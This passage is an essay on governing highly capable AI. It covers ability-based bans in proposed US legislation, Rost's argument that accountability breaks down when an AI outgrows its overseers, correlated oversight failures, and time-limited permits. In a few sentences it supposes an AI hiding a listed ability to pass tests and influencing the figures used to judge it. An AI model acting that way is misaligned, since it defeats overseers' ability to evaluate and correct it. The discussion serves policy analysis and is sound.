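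Lawmakers can instead name the abilities they fear. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence and also any system with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Testing for one such ability is much easier than ranking a mind's overall intelligence. To find out whether a model helps people plan a weapon, researchers can compare plans made by a group with the model and a group without it, provided experts can mark the plans safely.

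A list can easily be too broad or too short. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, so a literal reading would ban it. A system with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to list would be legal, and a model that hid a listed ability could pass the test. The bill's general clause on systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" is meant to cover dangers the list omits. Applying that clause requires no comparison of intelligence, but nobody can safely test whether a system meets it by letting the system try.

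The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft for the House of Representatives, takes another approach. Its defined terms include "frontier model", "catastrophic risk" and "independent verification organization", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Rules about catastrophic risk can cover a dangerous system that is less intelligent than people. But someone competent must still estimate the risk, so the difficulty of judging a very capable system remains.

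### Overseers who can't follow the work

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this difficulty affects more than the threshold. Political theorists assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds, and Rost thinks the usual ways of holding power to account depend on this. Rost's main example is a superintelligence that holds limited governing powers, but the paper extends the argument to any AI system that outgrows its overseers faster than they can develop tools to interpret it.

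Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Rost divides accountability into three parts. Overseers must be able to see how an institution reasons, make it justify its decisions, and punish poor performance. With a central bank, one part can make up for another. A bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question and replace its governor. With a superintelligence, Rost argues, all three would fail together, because each depends on overseers being able to evaluate what it does.

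Suppose each of three checks misses a serious failure one time in five. If they work independently, all three will miss it less than one time in 100. If they all rely on the same judgement and that judgement is wrong one time in five, all three will miss it one time in five. Adding a fourth check that relies on the same judgement wouldn't help.

Part of Rost's conclusion is true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to undermine the checks that work for existing institutions, so those checks fail whenever the gap is radical. This leaves open how large the gap has to be. Rost also considers the objection that a ruler nobody can understand was bound to fail the standards of democratic theory, and replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same framework. That shows that not everything fails under the framework, but none of those institutions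 is far beyond human understanding.

Courts and legislatures already oversee specialists whose work they couldn't do. Few legislators could set interest rates, but they can see whether inflation is close to its target, much as Socrates' layman could count recovered patients. They also employ economists who can follow the central bank's reasoning. EU governments send their own experts to examine the European Commission's proposals, and judges can annul the Commission's decisions. Overseers can rely on experts for the ability they lack, so a legislature doesn't need to match the central bank as long as it can hire someone who does.

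*State v. Loomis* (2016) shows that oversight can fail without any such gap. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required that judges be warned about the program's limits, and it let the scores inform a sentence but not determine it. COMPAS was a simple statistical model that experts could have understood if they had been allowed to see it. Without needing to see the method, researchers later checked its predictions against what offenders went on to do and found them no better than those of untrained volunteers.

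These cases count against the idea that overseers must personally match those they oversee, but they support a weaker version of Rost's argument. If a machine surpassed all humans, as in the Future of Life Institute's wording, there would be nobody to hire who could match it. A legislature could ask a second AI system for advice, but Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the second system might miss the same problems.

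People could still use results as evidence, though Rost points out that a superintelligence might influence the figures they judged it by, like Conitzer's humans who bred the anteaters they were praised for killing. Central banks are usually less tempted to do this because a separate statistical office measures inflation. Rost suggests giving an AI authority only in areas where people can assess the outcomes.

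Overseers can also set a time limit, which requires no evaluation. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, but only for six months, and his term ended then whether or not the senators understood his strategy. A permit for an AI system could likewise expire unless its developer proved that renewing it was safe. Rost notes that the Roman arrangement worked because the dictator was only somewhat more powerful than everyone else and cared about his reputation. With a fixed date, overseers know when to switch a system off even if they can't judge its work, but they must still be able to switch it off.
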